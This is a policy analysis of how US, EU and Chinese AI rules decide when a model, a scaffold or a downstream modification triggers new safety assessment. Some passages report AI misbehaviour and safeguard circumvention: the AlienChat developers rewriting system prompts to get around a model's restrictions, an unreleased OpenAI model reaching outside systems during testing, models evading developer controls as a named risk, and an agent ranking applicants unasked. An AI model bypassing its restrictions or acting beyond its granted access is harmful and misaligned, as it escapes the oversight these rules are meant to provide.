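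The wording fits changes to the weights less well, because retraining a model without changing its release isn't obviously a change in "how such model is deployed". Yet the bill's rules for counting compute use the same term, listing fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside any "other substantial modification". The drafters seem to have meant two different things by it. A developer might argue that a retrained model with the same features needs no report, although regulators could reply that it is a new model.

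The bill is also less clear than SB 53 about small firms. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model using enough computing power, but omits SB 53's words "the person has used". A firm that fine-tunes a model trained with 2×10^26 operations would therefore have a weaker defence under the bill, though it would still be far from the higher tiers, which begin at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

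Companies in the top tier, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would mainly assess the company, regularly reviewing its framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigations to judge whether they keep risk at an acceptable level. If the verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend that model's development, release or internal use.

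The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The department would have to take better algorithms into account. The ban on lowering the threshold is hard to reconcile with the evidence on inference and fine-tuning. If smaller models become dangerous because people can improve them cheaply after release, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

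Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's coverage. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate "a lab and its frontier models", so both the company and its models would be assessed. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

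Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text, written for a few congressional offices, translated the company's published proposals and left out some things it would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted and rejected the reply. The dispute is mostly about when the government may intervene, and much less about whether evaluators should look at labs, models or products.

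The White House has gone furthest towards treating the company as the unit of assessment. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The commitments apply to companies that signed, so nobody has to decide whether a particular model passes a threshold.

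### A control on the weights themselves

The rule based most purely on weights never took full effect. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most destinations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

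The rule essentially controlled a file containing the model's weights, regardless of the scaffold, the tools or the buyer's product plans. It exempted weights that a developer had already published, because a licence can't stop people from downloading what is freely available. It also didn't stop foreign customers from using the model through an online interface, since the weights would stay on the developer's servers.

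This unit suited the rule's purpose, because a developer can't take back weights once someone else has them. But a regulator can't use a rule about possession to determine whether a particular agent is safe to use. The state laws still reflect some of the same concern by requiring large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft.

### China's rules on services

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

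The Measures contain no compute threshold. A company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and have no duties under them until it offered a service. A two-person start-up that builds a chat app on someone else's model has duties from the first day. The purchasing agent would probably be exempt, because the firm sells it to factories, not to the public.

In China, a service provider is responsible for the content its service generates. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, sets out how to test the service's answers. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions are mostly about prohibited content, such as material that threatens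 state security or discriminates against a group. A high score means that the service avoids such content, but it is little evidence of how capable an agent is.

The model still matters under this approach. TC260-003 requires a provider that builds on another company's model to use one that has already been through the filing process. An app that calls such a model directly can register with local authorities through a simpler process.

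Under Chinese rules from 2018, providers of online services must reassess a service if, for example, they add a function that could influence opinion, adopt new technology that significantly changes this influence, or see a large increase in users. A better scaffold could count as new technology if it significantly changed the service's influence on opinion. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE has a trigger based on growth in users. Such a trigger makes sense only if the law assesses a service, because a model's weights are the same however many people use them.

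### The AlienChat case

A criminal case in Shanghai dealt more closely with a product's settings. AlienChat was a companion app in which users talked to AI characters. Its developers connected the app to an existing language model, which they hadn't trained, and wrote system prompts setting out how the model should behave.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted two developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. The court found that they had written and changed the system prompts to get around the model's built-in restrictions, and that this allowed the model to keep producing obscene content. It therefore treated the developers as the producers of the content, although the model generated the words and users steered the conversations. The developers appealed, and a higher court in Shanghai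 heard the case in January 2026.

The central dispute is what the prompts were for. The defence maintained that they were meant to make the characters more lifelike and emotionally responsive, and that the sexual content came from private exchanges between users and a model. If a court accepted that, it would be harder to call the developers the producers of that content. But it was the developers who chose to loosen the model's restrictions and who could have reversed that choice by editing a few lines of text.

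The case sets no rule about what to test before release, because Chinese judgments don't generally bind other courts and this one applied the criminal law on obscenity after the fact. But it does show that a court can examine a prompt as evidence and base responsibility on it. Under SB 53, the same edit would almost certainly not have changed anyone's duties, because it used no training compute and the people who made it had not trained a model.

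### The units compared

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it assesses or controls | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Models above 10^26 operations, and large developers' own safety frameworks | A new or "substantially modified" model, with the developer largely deciding what that means; yearly review of the framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The same, plus a disclosure statement about the company | The same; for the statement, two years, a change in ownership of the model or a material change in the reported information |
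| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, and their derivatives, including copies combined with other software | Yearly re-evaluation; fine-tuning with 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million creates a new covered model |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill in the House | Models above 10^26 operations; for the largest developers, mainly the company | A new model or a significant change in deployment, such as a new feature or released weights |
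| Anthropic's draft (federal) | Unofficial draft | The lab and its frontier models | Periodic evaluation |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company's safety team and internal controls | No model-based trigger in the steps announced in December |
| Export control on weights | Withdrawn in 2025 | Unpublished weights of the most advanced models | Each export that needs a licence |
| Interim Measures (China) | In force | Generative AI services offered to the public | New functions, new technology or many more users, under the 2018 assessment rules |

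## When must the original developer assess its model again?

In California, a developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, and it largely decides which changes count. Under the EU's rules, most changes that a developer makes to its own model don't create a new model, so the developer must keep assessing the same model for as long as it exists.

### One model from the first training run onwards

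Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives the model its general abilities. Everything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, both before and after release. The Commission chose this rule because developers compress models, merge the weights of several, or train one to imitate another, and it would be hard to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

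Suppose the developer of the purchasing agent's model fine-tunes it for office work, later adds a long round of reinforcement learning, and then offers a version with a built-in browser. The Commission treats all three versions as one model, even if customers see them as three products with different names. That model already has systemic-risk status because of its 5×10^25 FLOP of training compute, so the developer doesn't go through classification again. The developer still has to keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. Only another large pre-training run would create a new model.

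A model that starts below the 10^25 FLOP threshold can reach it later, so its developer should track training compute throughout the model's life. For example, a long round of reinforcement learning after release could take a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP over the threshold, and the developer would then have to notify the Commission.

A law that treated each version as a new model could be easy to avoid, even though it might sound stricter. If it counted only the computing used for each version, a developer could release a series of small updates without ever coming near the threshold. The Commission's rule adds up the computing across versions. The duty to assess also continues between releases, for example when someone finds a new way to misuse a model that hasn't changed.

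The rule is looser in that a new version doesn't automatically require a full new assessment. A model can go through post-training as large as its first training run, as Grok 4 did, and still count as the same model. The developer is mainly responsible for noticing that the old assessment no longer fits. A rule requiring a full assessment of every version would catch this case without relying on the developer's judgement. But it would require the same work for a minor fix, and a developer that releases weekly updates would probably do all its assessments badly. The Commission's choice seems better, provided that developers know which changes call for a new assessment. Most of that detail is in the EU's code of practice.

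### Testing the model as people will use it

The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, applies to providers of models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in another way.

The chapter covers models, not AI systems, but it defines a model broadly: versions with access to different tools are versions of the same model. The developer's assessment must cover the most advanced versions, those in wide use, and those with few or no safeguards. It must also account for the software that others may build around the model and the computing power available to it in use, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee them.

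Appendix 3.2 turns this into rules for elicitation. It lists scaffolding, tools, inference compute, prompts and fine-tuning as things for testers to adjust, and it sets two minimum standards. First, testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model. In a test of hacking ability, for example, they would need to match the scaffold and token budget of a capable criminal group.

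Second, the test must match the model's expected use, with equivalent scaffolds and tools. Expected use includes products that the developer is planning. It also includes products that people already build on similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out the same use of its own model.

Testing a model as it is expected to be used would prevent some misleadingly low scores. A developer that plans to sell a coding agent with a command line and a limit of 50 million tokens couldn't rely on a test in a bare scaffold with a limit of one million. Testers must also have enough engineering support to find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations.

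The standard for misuse is vaguer, because the chapter gives no budget, team size or timescale for the people whose elicitation the testers have to match. For theft of the weights, it describes the outside attackers as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. For misuse, one developer might assume a lone hacker with $100 to spend on tokens, and another a gang with $100,000. AISI's results on cyberattacks suggest that they could reach quite different conclusions about the same model.

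### Leaving room for later improvements

Even good elicitation shows only what testers can get out of a model at the time. Under Commitment 4 of the code, developers must therefore leave a safety margin before they accept a serious risk. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the test, elicitation that fell short, and safeguards that people get around. For each serious risk, developers normally define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

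The code doesn't contain a formula, but an invented example shows how a margin could work. A developer measures hacking ability on a scale from 0 to 100 and decides that its current safeguards are adequate up to a score of 60. The model scores 40. The developer expects better scaffolds, more tools and larger budgets to add 15 points before the next assessment. That would bring the score to 55, still below 60, so the developer accepts the risk and releases the model.

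The remaining five points have to cover everything else that could go wrong, including weak elicitation. In coding tests, the same model's scores often differ by about five points across a few well-connected scaffolds, so this developer has left itself very little margin for error.

Then a new scaffold adds 25 points. The model now scores 65, above the limit of 60, although its weights haven't changed. If the improvements the developer originally expected also work with the new scaffold, the score could rise to as much as 80, although such gains usually overlap. The developer can no longer treat the risk as acceptable under its own criteria. It has to restrict or withdraw the model, strengthen the safeguards, or combine these measures, and then repeat the assessment. It may not have to withdraw the model, because the limit of 60 was based on the old safeguards and better ones might justify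 a limit of 70.

A smaller gain should also reopen the assessment. If the scaffold had added 18 points, the score would be 58, still below the limit. But the developer released the model on the assumption that the gain would be no more than 15 points, and only two points would be left for further improvement. The code requires a developer to state, in its report to the AI Office, the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If the developer lists "later enhancements add more than 15 points" as one of these conditions, both it and the AI Office will have a clear test.

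### Changes that reopen the assessment

Under Measure 7.6 of the code, changes outside the weights can require a developer to update its report. The developer must do so when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The measure's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities "through further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", a material change in how people use the model or build it into products, and a serious incident.

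Developers may also have to update the report because testing methods have improved, even if the model and its uses are the same. OpenAI found that two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. A similar finding in a test of dangerous capabilities could make an earlier test obsolete.

The deadline depends on who made the change. If the purchasing agent's developer decides to give its model a browser that materially changes what the model can do, the developer must finish a full new assessment and update the report before releasing the browser. It can reuse parts of the old assessment that still fit. If an outside firm builds a much better scaffold, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to reassess after it becomes aware of the problem, with no fixed number of days.

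The code does not make the developer wait for the AI Office's approval in either case. The office normally receives the updated report within five business days of the developer's final sign-off, but a developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 if it sends an interim version first.

The code also requires the developer to keep checking for changes it might not know about, such as new scaffolds. It must run lighter tests at points that it chooses and justifies in advance. It can define these points by time, training compute, inference compute or the model's access to tools. After release, it must monitor the model, including inside its own products, and the code suggests methods such as watching software repositories and public forums. It must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, unless the model is no riskier than one the developer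 has already assessed.

As a backstop, developers must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if nothing relevant has changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment. Older models that remain on sale have no such deadline. This is a weakness because a cheap older model in a new scaffold might do what only the best model could do a year earlier, and the developer would have to notice this without a scheduled review.

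### What the companies have committed to

Before the code existed, the leading developers had written their own re-testing rules. The first versions used a numerical measure called "effective compute", which combines the amount of training compute with the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer uses three times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

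OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, set the interval at a fourfold increase or three months of post-training improvements, whichever came first. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress.

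The time limits were a sensible addition because they require a new test however a model has improved, including through a better scaffold, which a compute multiple doesn't measure. But in October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had missed its own deadline for the latest round of tests by three days, according to the company's page on the policy, Anthropic (2026). Some of the tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

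The 2023 policy had also asked for tests that left room for a sixfold increase in effective compute before the model became dangerous. In one field, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish this buffer, because its methods couldn't give confident predictions. It replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts and extended the three months to six, so that teams could spend more time on each round. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept a safety margin but didn't quantify it, allowing the company to release a model without stronger safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds.

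Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, relies mainly on a regular schedule. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some internal ones. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It also adds one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as automating AI research.

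The Risk Reports also cover older models, which the code's six-monthly updates may not. But a new scaffold for an existing model doesn't clearly fit either of the separate triggers, so under this policy it might not be covered until the next report, up to six months later. Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond this policy in separate documents.

The consequences of a new assessment are also less automatic than before. Anthropic originally committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 it stopped promising to meet its recommended safety standards regardless of what competitors do. It does promise to explain in each Risk Report why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

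OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company complies with the EU's code and with SB 53. OpenAI will update a model's report if the basis for accepting its risks is materially undermined. The framework's examples are further post-training, riskier use or integration into OpenAI's own systems, and a serious incident. It doesn't mention added tools or increased inference compute, both of which the code names. The list is illustrative, and the document is a public summary of a fuller framework, so OpenAI may well treat those changes as triggers. But an outsider can't tell from the summary whether a higher token limit would lead to a new report. The summary states that OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, which is a weaker commitment than the code's.

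Google DeepMind had dropped its fixed multiple by February 2025. Its revised framework called for regular tests with an alert threshold low enough to warn the company before a model reached a dangerous level.

| | Regular schedule | Events that bring a new assessment or report | First numerical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Six-monthly update for the most capable models, with exceptions | Material changes, including added tools and more inference compute | None |
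| Anthropic | Risk Report every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | 4× effective compute or three months of post-training |
| OpenAI | Decision every six months on whether to update | Material changes, with post-training, integrations and incidents as examples | More than 2× effective compute |
| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | Regular tests, with no fixed interval | A score above the alert threshold | 6× effective compute or three months of fine-tuning |

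All three companies have replaced numerical triggers for reassessment with judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives one reason: advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often and with less additional training. A rule that waits for compute to double would miss many of those improvements. The drawback is that the company decides what "significantly more capable" means, whereas outsiders could, at least in principle, check a multiple or a date.

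OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 shows that judgement can also favour caution. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, after further tests, the company concluded that the model had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". OpenAI published its warning before the evidence was conclusive, and it assessed the model together with the tools that would make it dangerous.

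eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began to rewrite its framework, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during testing. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run at the frontier. Training itself would then trigger a new assessment, before there is a new version to release. This fits the EU's single-lifecycle rule better than it fits a law that covers only releases.

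### Models the Commission has excused or designated

If a provider persuades the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the 10^25 threshold, the stricter duties end on the day the provider hears of the decision. But the Commission's guidelines require the provider to notify it again if any of the facts behind the decision has changed substantially or is going to, or if the provider learns that the decision depended on seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

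Say a developer has a model trained with 1.2×10^25 FLOP, and the Commission excuses it because its benchmark results are well behind those of the leading models. The developer said in its application that customers would use the model only for text. A year later, the developer plans to add a browser and a machine for running code, and its tests show that the model can now compete with the leading models on cybersecurity tasks. The developer must notify the Commission before the release, because it already knows that the facts will change. If it had left its plans for these tools out of the application, the Commission could reach the same result by treating the original information as incomplete.

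An excused model is compared with the most advanced models of the day, so an improvement doesn't always matter. If it rises from 40 to 65 on a test while the leading models rise from 70 to 95, it is as far behind as before, and the developer has a good case for staying excused. The safety margin does not depend on how other models perform, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous even if other models are better at it.

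The provider of a designated model must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and another six months if the Commission isn't persuaded. The provider's reasons must be objective and detailed and must have arisen since the designation. The easiest argument would again be that newer models have overtaken this one.

It is less clear whether removing a tool would count, even if the tool contributed to the designation. The provider could argue that the model no longer has access to it. The Commission might reply that removing the tool is only a safeguard, which it doesn't accept as a reason to excuse a model that passed the threshold, and that anyone could connect the tool again. That reply seems stronger if the provider has published the weights than if the model runs only on the provider's servers.

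### What if nobody could have foreseen the scaffold?

Developers can fairly object that they can't predict every scaffold built around their model. Thousands of firms and hobbyists work on scaffolds, and some of the biggest gains have come from changing as few as two settings.

The code doesn't require that much foresight. Developers have to consider reasonably foreseeable uses, and to set a safety margin they have to estimate how much later scaffolds will add to a model's capability. They can do this without knowing how those scaffolds will work. OpenAI already accepts part of this reasoning. It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving.

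The weakness of this answer is that the margin is hard to estimate. Bridge designers have decades of data on traffic, but the data on enhancements is too poor for good forecasts. Anthropic abandoned the most careful attempt to set a fixed buffer. The company says in its policy's change log that such a buffer is still a goal, but that the science of evaluation isn't mature enough. A margin based on typical gains will also fail in the unusual cases that matter most.

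A developer could respond with a much larger margin. In the example with a score of 40 and a limit of 60, a margin of 25 points would have been enough to cover the new scaffold, but it would also have held back the model or forced the developer to add costly safeguards, even if nobody had ever built that scaffold. With a margin of 15, the developer accepts a higher chance of being wrong and relies on monitoring to detect the error.

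That is a reasonable risk when the model runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can strengthen its filters or withdraw the model within days. It is harder to justify for a model with published weights, because a new report to the AI Office won't change what people can do with copies they have already downloaded. Before publishing the weights, the developer would need a margin large enough to cover several years of improvements.

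## When does a change by someone else create a new regulated model or system?

Once a developer releases a model, others may retrain it or build it into products the developer never planned. Under the EU AI Act, someone who retrains a model heavily can become the provider of a new model. Someone who alters a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, can become the provider of that system. The rule for models depends on training compute and the rules for systems depend mainly on purpose, so a firm can make an agent much more capable without any of these rules applying.

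### The one-third rule

The Act's recitals accept that a company can turn a general-purpose model into a new one by modifying or fine-tuning it, but the Act doesn't specify how big the change must be. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier (someone other than the original provider who changes a model) becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

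The purchasing agent's model took 5×10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold is about 1.67×10^25 FLOP. If the software firm fine-tunes the model with 10^23 FLOP, it uses 0.2% of the original compute, which is far below the threshold. If the firm builds a new scaffold, it uses no training compute, so the criterion can't apply, however good the scaffold is.

The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Training compute is estimated as 6·P·D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves P unchanged, so a modifier reaches the threshold by training on roughly a third as many tokens as the original developer used. For the purchasing agent's model, that is about 7 trillion tokens. The firm's 10^23 FLOP would be enough for about 42 billion, and a few thousand past orders would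 contain far fewer.

Above the line, the Commission expects the model to have changed enough that regulators and firms building on it need new documentation. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of data, which justifies requiring a copyright policy and a public summary of that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission thinks its provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. These expectations are plausible, but the Commission gives no measurements to show why the line should be a third rather than a tenth.

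Someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model only has to cover the modification in their documentation, copyright policy and data summary. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier then takes on all the systemic-risk duties, and the guidelines don't limit these to the modification.

Few companies are in this position. In its FAQ on the guidelines, the European Commission calls cases where a modifier becomes a provider exceptional, though in the guidelines it expects the number to grow. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* cites an estimate that post-training may have made up 40% of the compute behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1. That would be two-thirds of the compute used before post-training, or twice the Commission's one-third threshold. A wealthy company that post-trained another developer's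 published weights with the same proportion of compute would become a provider.

It isn't clear how strictly the one-third threshold applies. The word "indicative" suggests that the Commission could treat a modification that used little compute as significant if it made a model much more dangerous. The guidelines expressly allow exceptions on both sides of the compute threshold that they use to define a general-purpose model, but they contain no such sentence about modifications. The FAQ refers specifically to modifications above one-third. A firm well below the one-third threshold can probably rely on it, although neither document binds the Court of Justice.

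Two companies can also take a model past the systemic-risk threshold together without either having the stricter duties. Suppose one trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5×10^24. The total of 1.05×10^25 is over the threshold, but the second company has added compute equal to only 31% of the original. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's consultation draft would have made the second company a provider for taking the combined total past 10^25. The final guidelines left this out. If the company had added 3×10^24, it would have been a provider. It would also have had the systemic-risk duties, because the original compute counts towards the new model's total.

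### When the modifier doesn't know the original figure

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission instead sets the line at a third of a general threshold. That threshold is the Act's 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and the Commission's own 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

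| Original model | Line if the modifier knows the figure | Line if it can't know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 1.67×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| 9×10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | 3×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |

For the purchasing agent's model, not knowing the original training compute lowers the line by a factor of five, which makes no difference to a firm using 10^23 FLOP. For the smaller model, the same fine-tuning is about 1% of the original compute, but a firm that doesn't know the original figure would be at three times the substitute line and would become a provider, even though the modification and its effects are the same whether or not the firm knows. A firm therefore has good reason to ask the developer for the figure before it starts, or at least for the numbers of parameters and tokens, from which it can estimate the compute.

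A firm that modifies a model must count only the computing that directly updates the parameters, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, the firm must also count computing used, for example, to generate private training data.

### Fine-tuning through an API

Many developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The firm uploads its past orders through an application programming interface (API), a connection between two companies' software. The developer trains the model on its own servers, and the firm can then use the adapted model but never receives a copy.

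When a customer chooses the data and pays for further training of a model, the European Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the original provider has modified it. Control over the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, the original provider would often count as the modifier. Its existing duties for the original model would then cover the adapted version, and no one would become a new provider.

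This is sensible as long as the developer can inspect the data, test the result and switch it off. It works less well if the contract keeps the data private, because only the customer knows what the model has learned. If the firm downloads published weights and trains them on its own machines, it is the modifier, and the one-third rule applies.

### Who becomes the provider of a changed system?

A high-risk system counts as new if someone substantially modifies it, regardless of how much compute the change uses. It then needs another conformity assessment, which is the check that a provider must complete before selling a high-risk system to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements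 or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider responsible for it, as long as it remains high-risk. The same applies to anyone who changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk. A company can also become the provider by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change the software.

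Hacker and Holweg would apply the branding rule to general-purpose models by analogy. If a business called Prompt Company renamed a model "PromptCompany-GPT" and gave it to its staff, it would become the model's provider. It would not become the provider if it chose the name "UnicornGPT", because that name doesn't suggest that the business helped develop the model. The rule has a purpose, since people may trust a product because of its name, but it is unrelated to the product's capabilities.

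When someone else takes over as provider, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to give them the information, technical access and other help they need, particularly for the conformity assessment. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) separately requires companies that supply tools, components or services for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and access they will give.

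The duty on suppliers has no matching opt-out, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. A chatbot company that forbids high-risk uses might therefore owe no help as the original provider but still owe it as the supplier of a component. The paper also notes that the Act apparently doesn't require a modifier to tell the original provider about a change, so the original provider may first hear of it when the modifier asks for help.

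Since the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, companies have until at least December 2027 to work this out.

### A recruiting tool and a swapped model

In one of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The vendor's assessment covered only the ranking of outside applicants, so the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

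Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might start using the system for every job it advertises, or retrain it on the past year's applications. It might also lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings, which would change who gets an interview without changing any code or training data. CERRE gives no definite answer for these cases because the answer depends largely on what the initial assessment covered. A vendor that assessed a wide range of settings has left its customers more freedom than one that assessed a single setting.

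The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model in its product with a newer one that significantly changes the accuracy of its rankings. The vendor hasn't trained anything, so the one-third rule doesn't apply. But the swap could be a substantial modification of the system if it goes beyond what the vendor planned for in its assessment. Requiring a new assessment would make sense, because the old test results are for a product with a different model. The firm behind the purchasing agent could make the same swap without a new assessment, because its agent isn't high-risk.

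A change to one product can also affect another that nobody has changed. In CERRE's hospital case, one system estimates each patient's risk from surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it on more recent patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The alarm system now receives scores that mean something slightly different from the scores it was tested with, and it may perform worse. The combination has changed, but neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. An agent that relies on other companies' agents could have the same problem.

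### An assistant that acquires a purpose

Another of CERRE's cases begins with a general-purpose assistant that isn't high-risk. If a company uses it to build a tool that reads CVs and returns a ranked shortlist, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The assistant is technically the same, and only its purpose has changed.

The answer is less clear if the company gives the assistant to all its staff and some people in HR use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. In a similar case, where an HR department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for an initial screening, Hacker and Holweg argue that the company immediately becomes a provider, even if a person checks the results. Their view is defensible for screening, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Applying it to every CV summary would turn many ordinary users into providers, which CERRE thinks would conflict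 with the Act's aim of proportionate rules. The Act's exemption for some systems that only do preparatory work is another reason to treat summaries more leniently.

In the last version of the case, the vendor gives the assistant tools and the ability to plan and act more independently. If someone asks it to organise the staffing of a new shop, it might rank the applicants without being told to. The relevant part of Article 25 covers people who change a system's purpose, but nobody has done so here. CERRE concludes that the provision is poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, identify a more general cause: the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries at deployment and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards.

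The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would settle some of these cases. A vendor that sells an assistant for any office task and does not consistently exclude recruitment would be the provider of a high-risk system from the start. If the vendor has clearly excluded recruitment and a customer uses the assistant to build a CV filter anyway, the customer would become the provider.

The remaining case is an assistant that ranks job applicants even though its vendor excluded recruitment and its customer never asked for a ranking. The vendor seems better placed to prevent this, because it can test how the assistant behaves with personnel files and block the ranking. But a customer that connects the assistant to those files makes the problem much more likely, and Article 25 provides no way to divide responsibility between them.

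### How a better scaffold escapes both sets of rules

A new scaffold can be a substantial modification. CERRE lists agent scaffolding, external tools and revised system prompts among the changes that could affect a high-risk system's compliance. But the concept of substantial modification applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so it doesn't cover the purchasing agent.

| Change by the firm | Provider of a new model? | Provider of a high-risk system? |
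|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with 10^23 FLOP | No, 0.2% of the original compute | No |
| Further training of its own copy with 2×10^25 FLOP | Yes, 40% | No |
| A different developer's model | No | No |
| A much better scaffold, with a browser and 20 times as many tokens | No | No |
| A feature that assigns warehouse shifts by past performance | No | Yes |

Only the shift feature gives the firm new duties, even though it may need only a few lines of code and a better scaffold can transform what an agent can do, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. This is reasonable if the law is meant only to govern the treatment of warehouse workers, but it is a serious gap if the law is also meant to detect when an agent gains new capabilities, such as the ability to break into a supplier's network.

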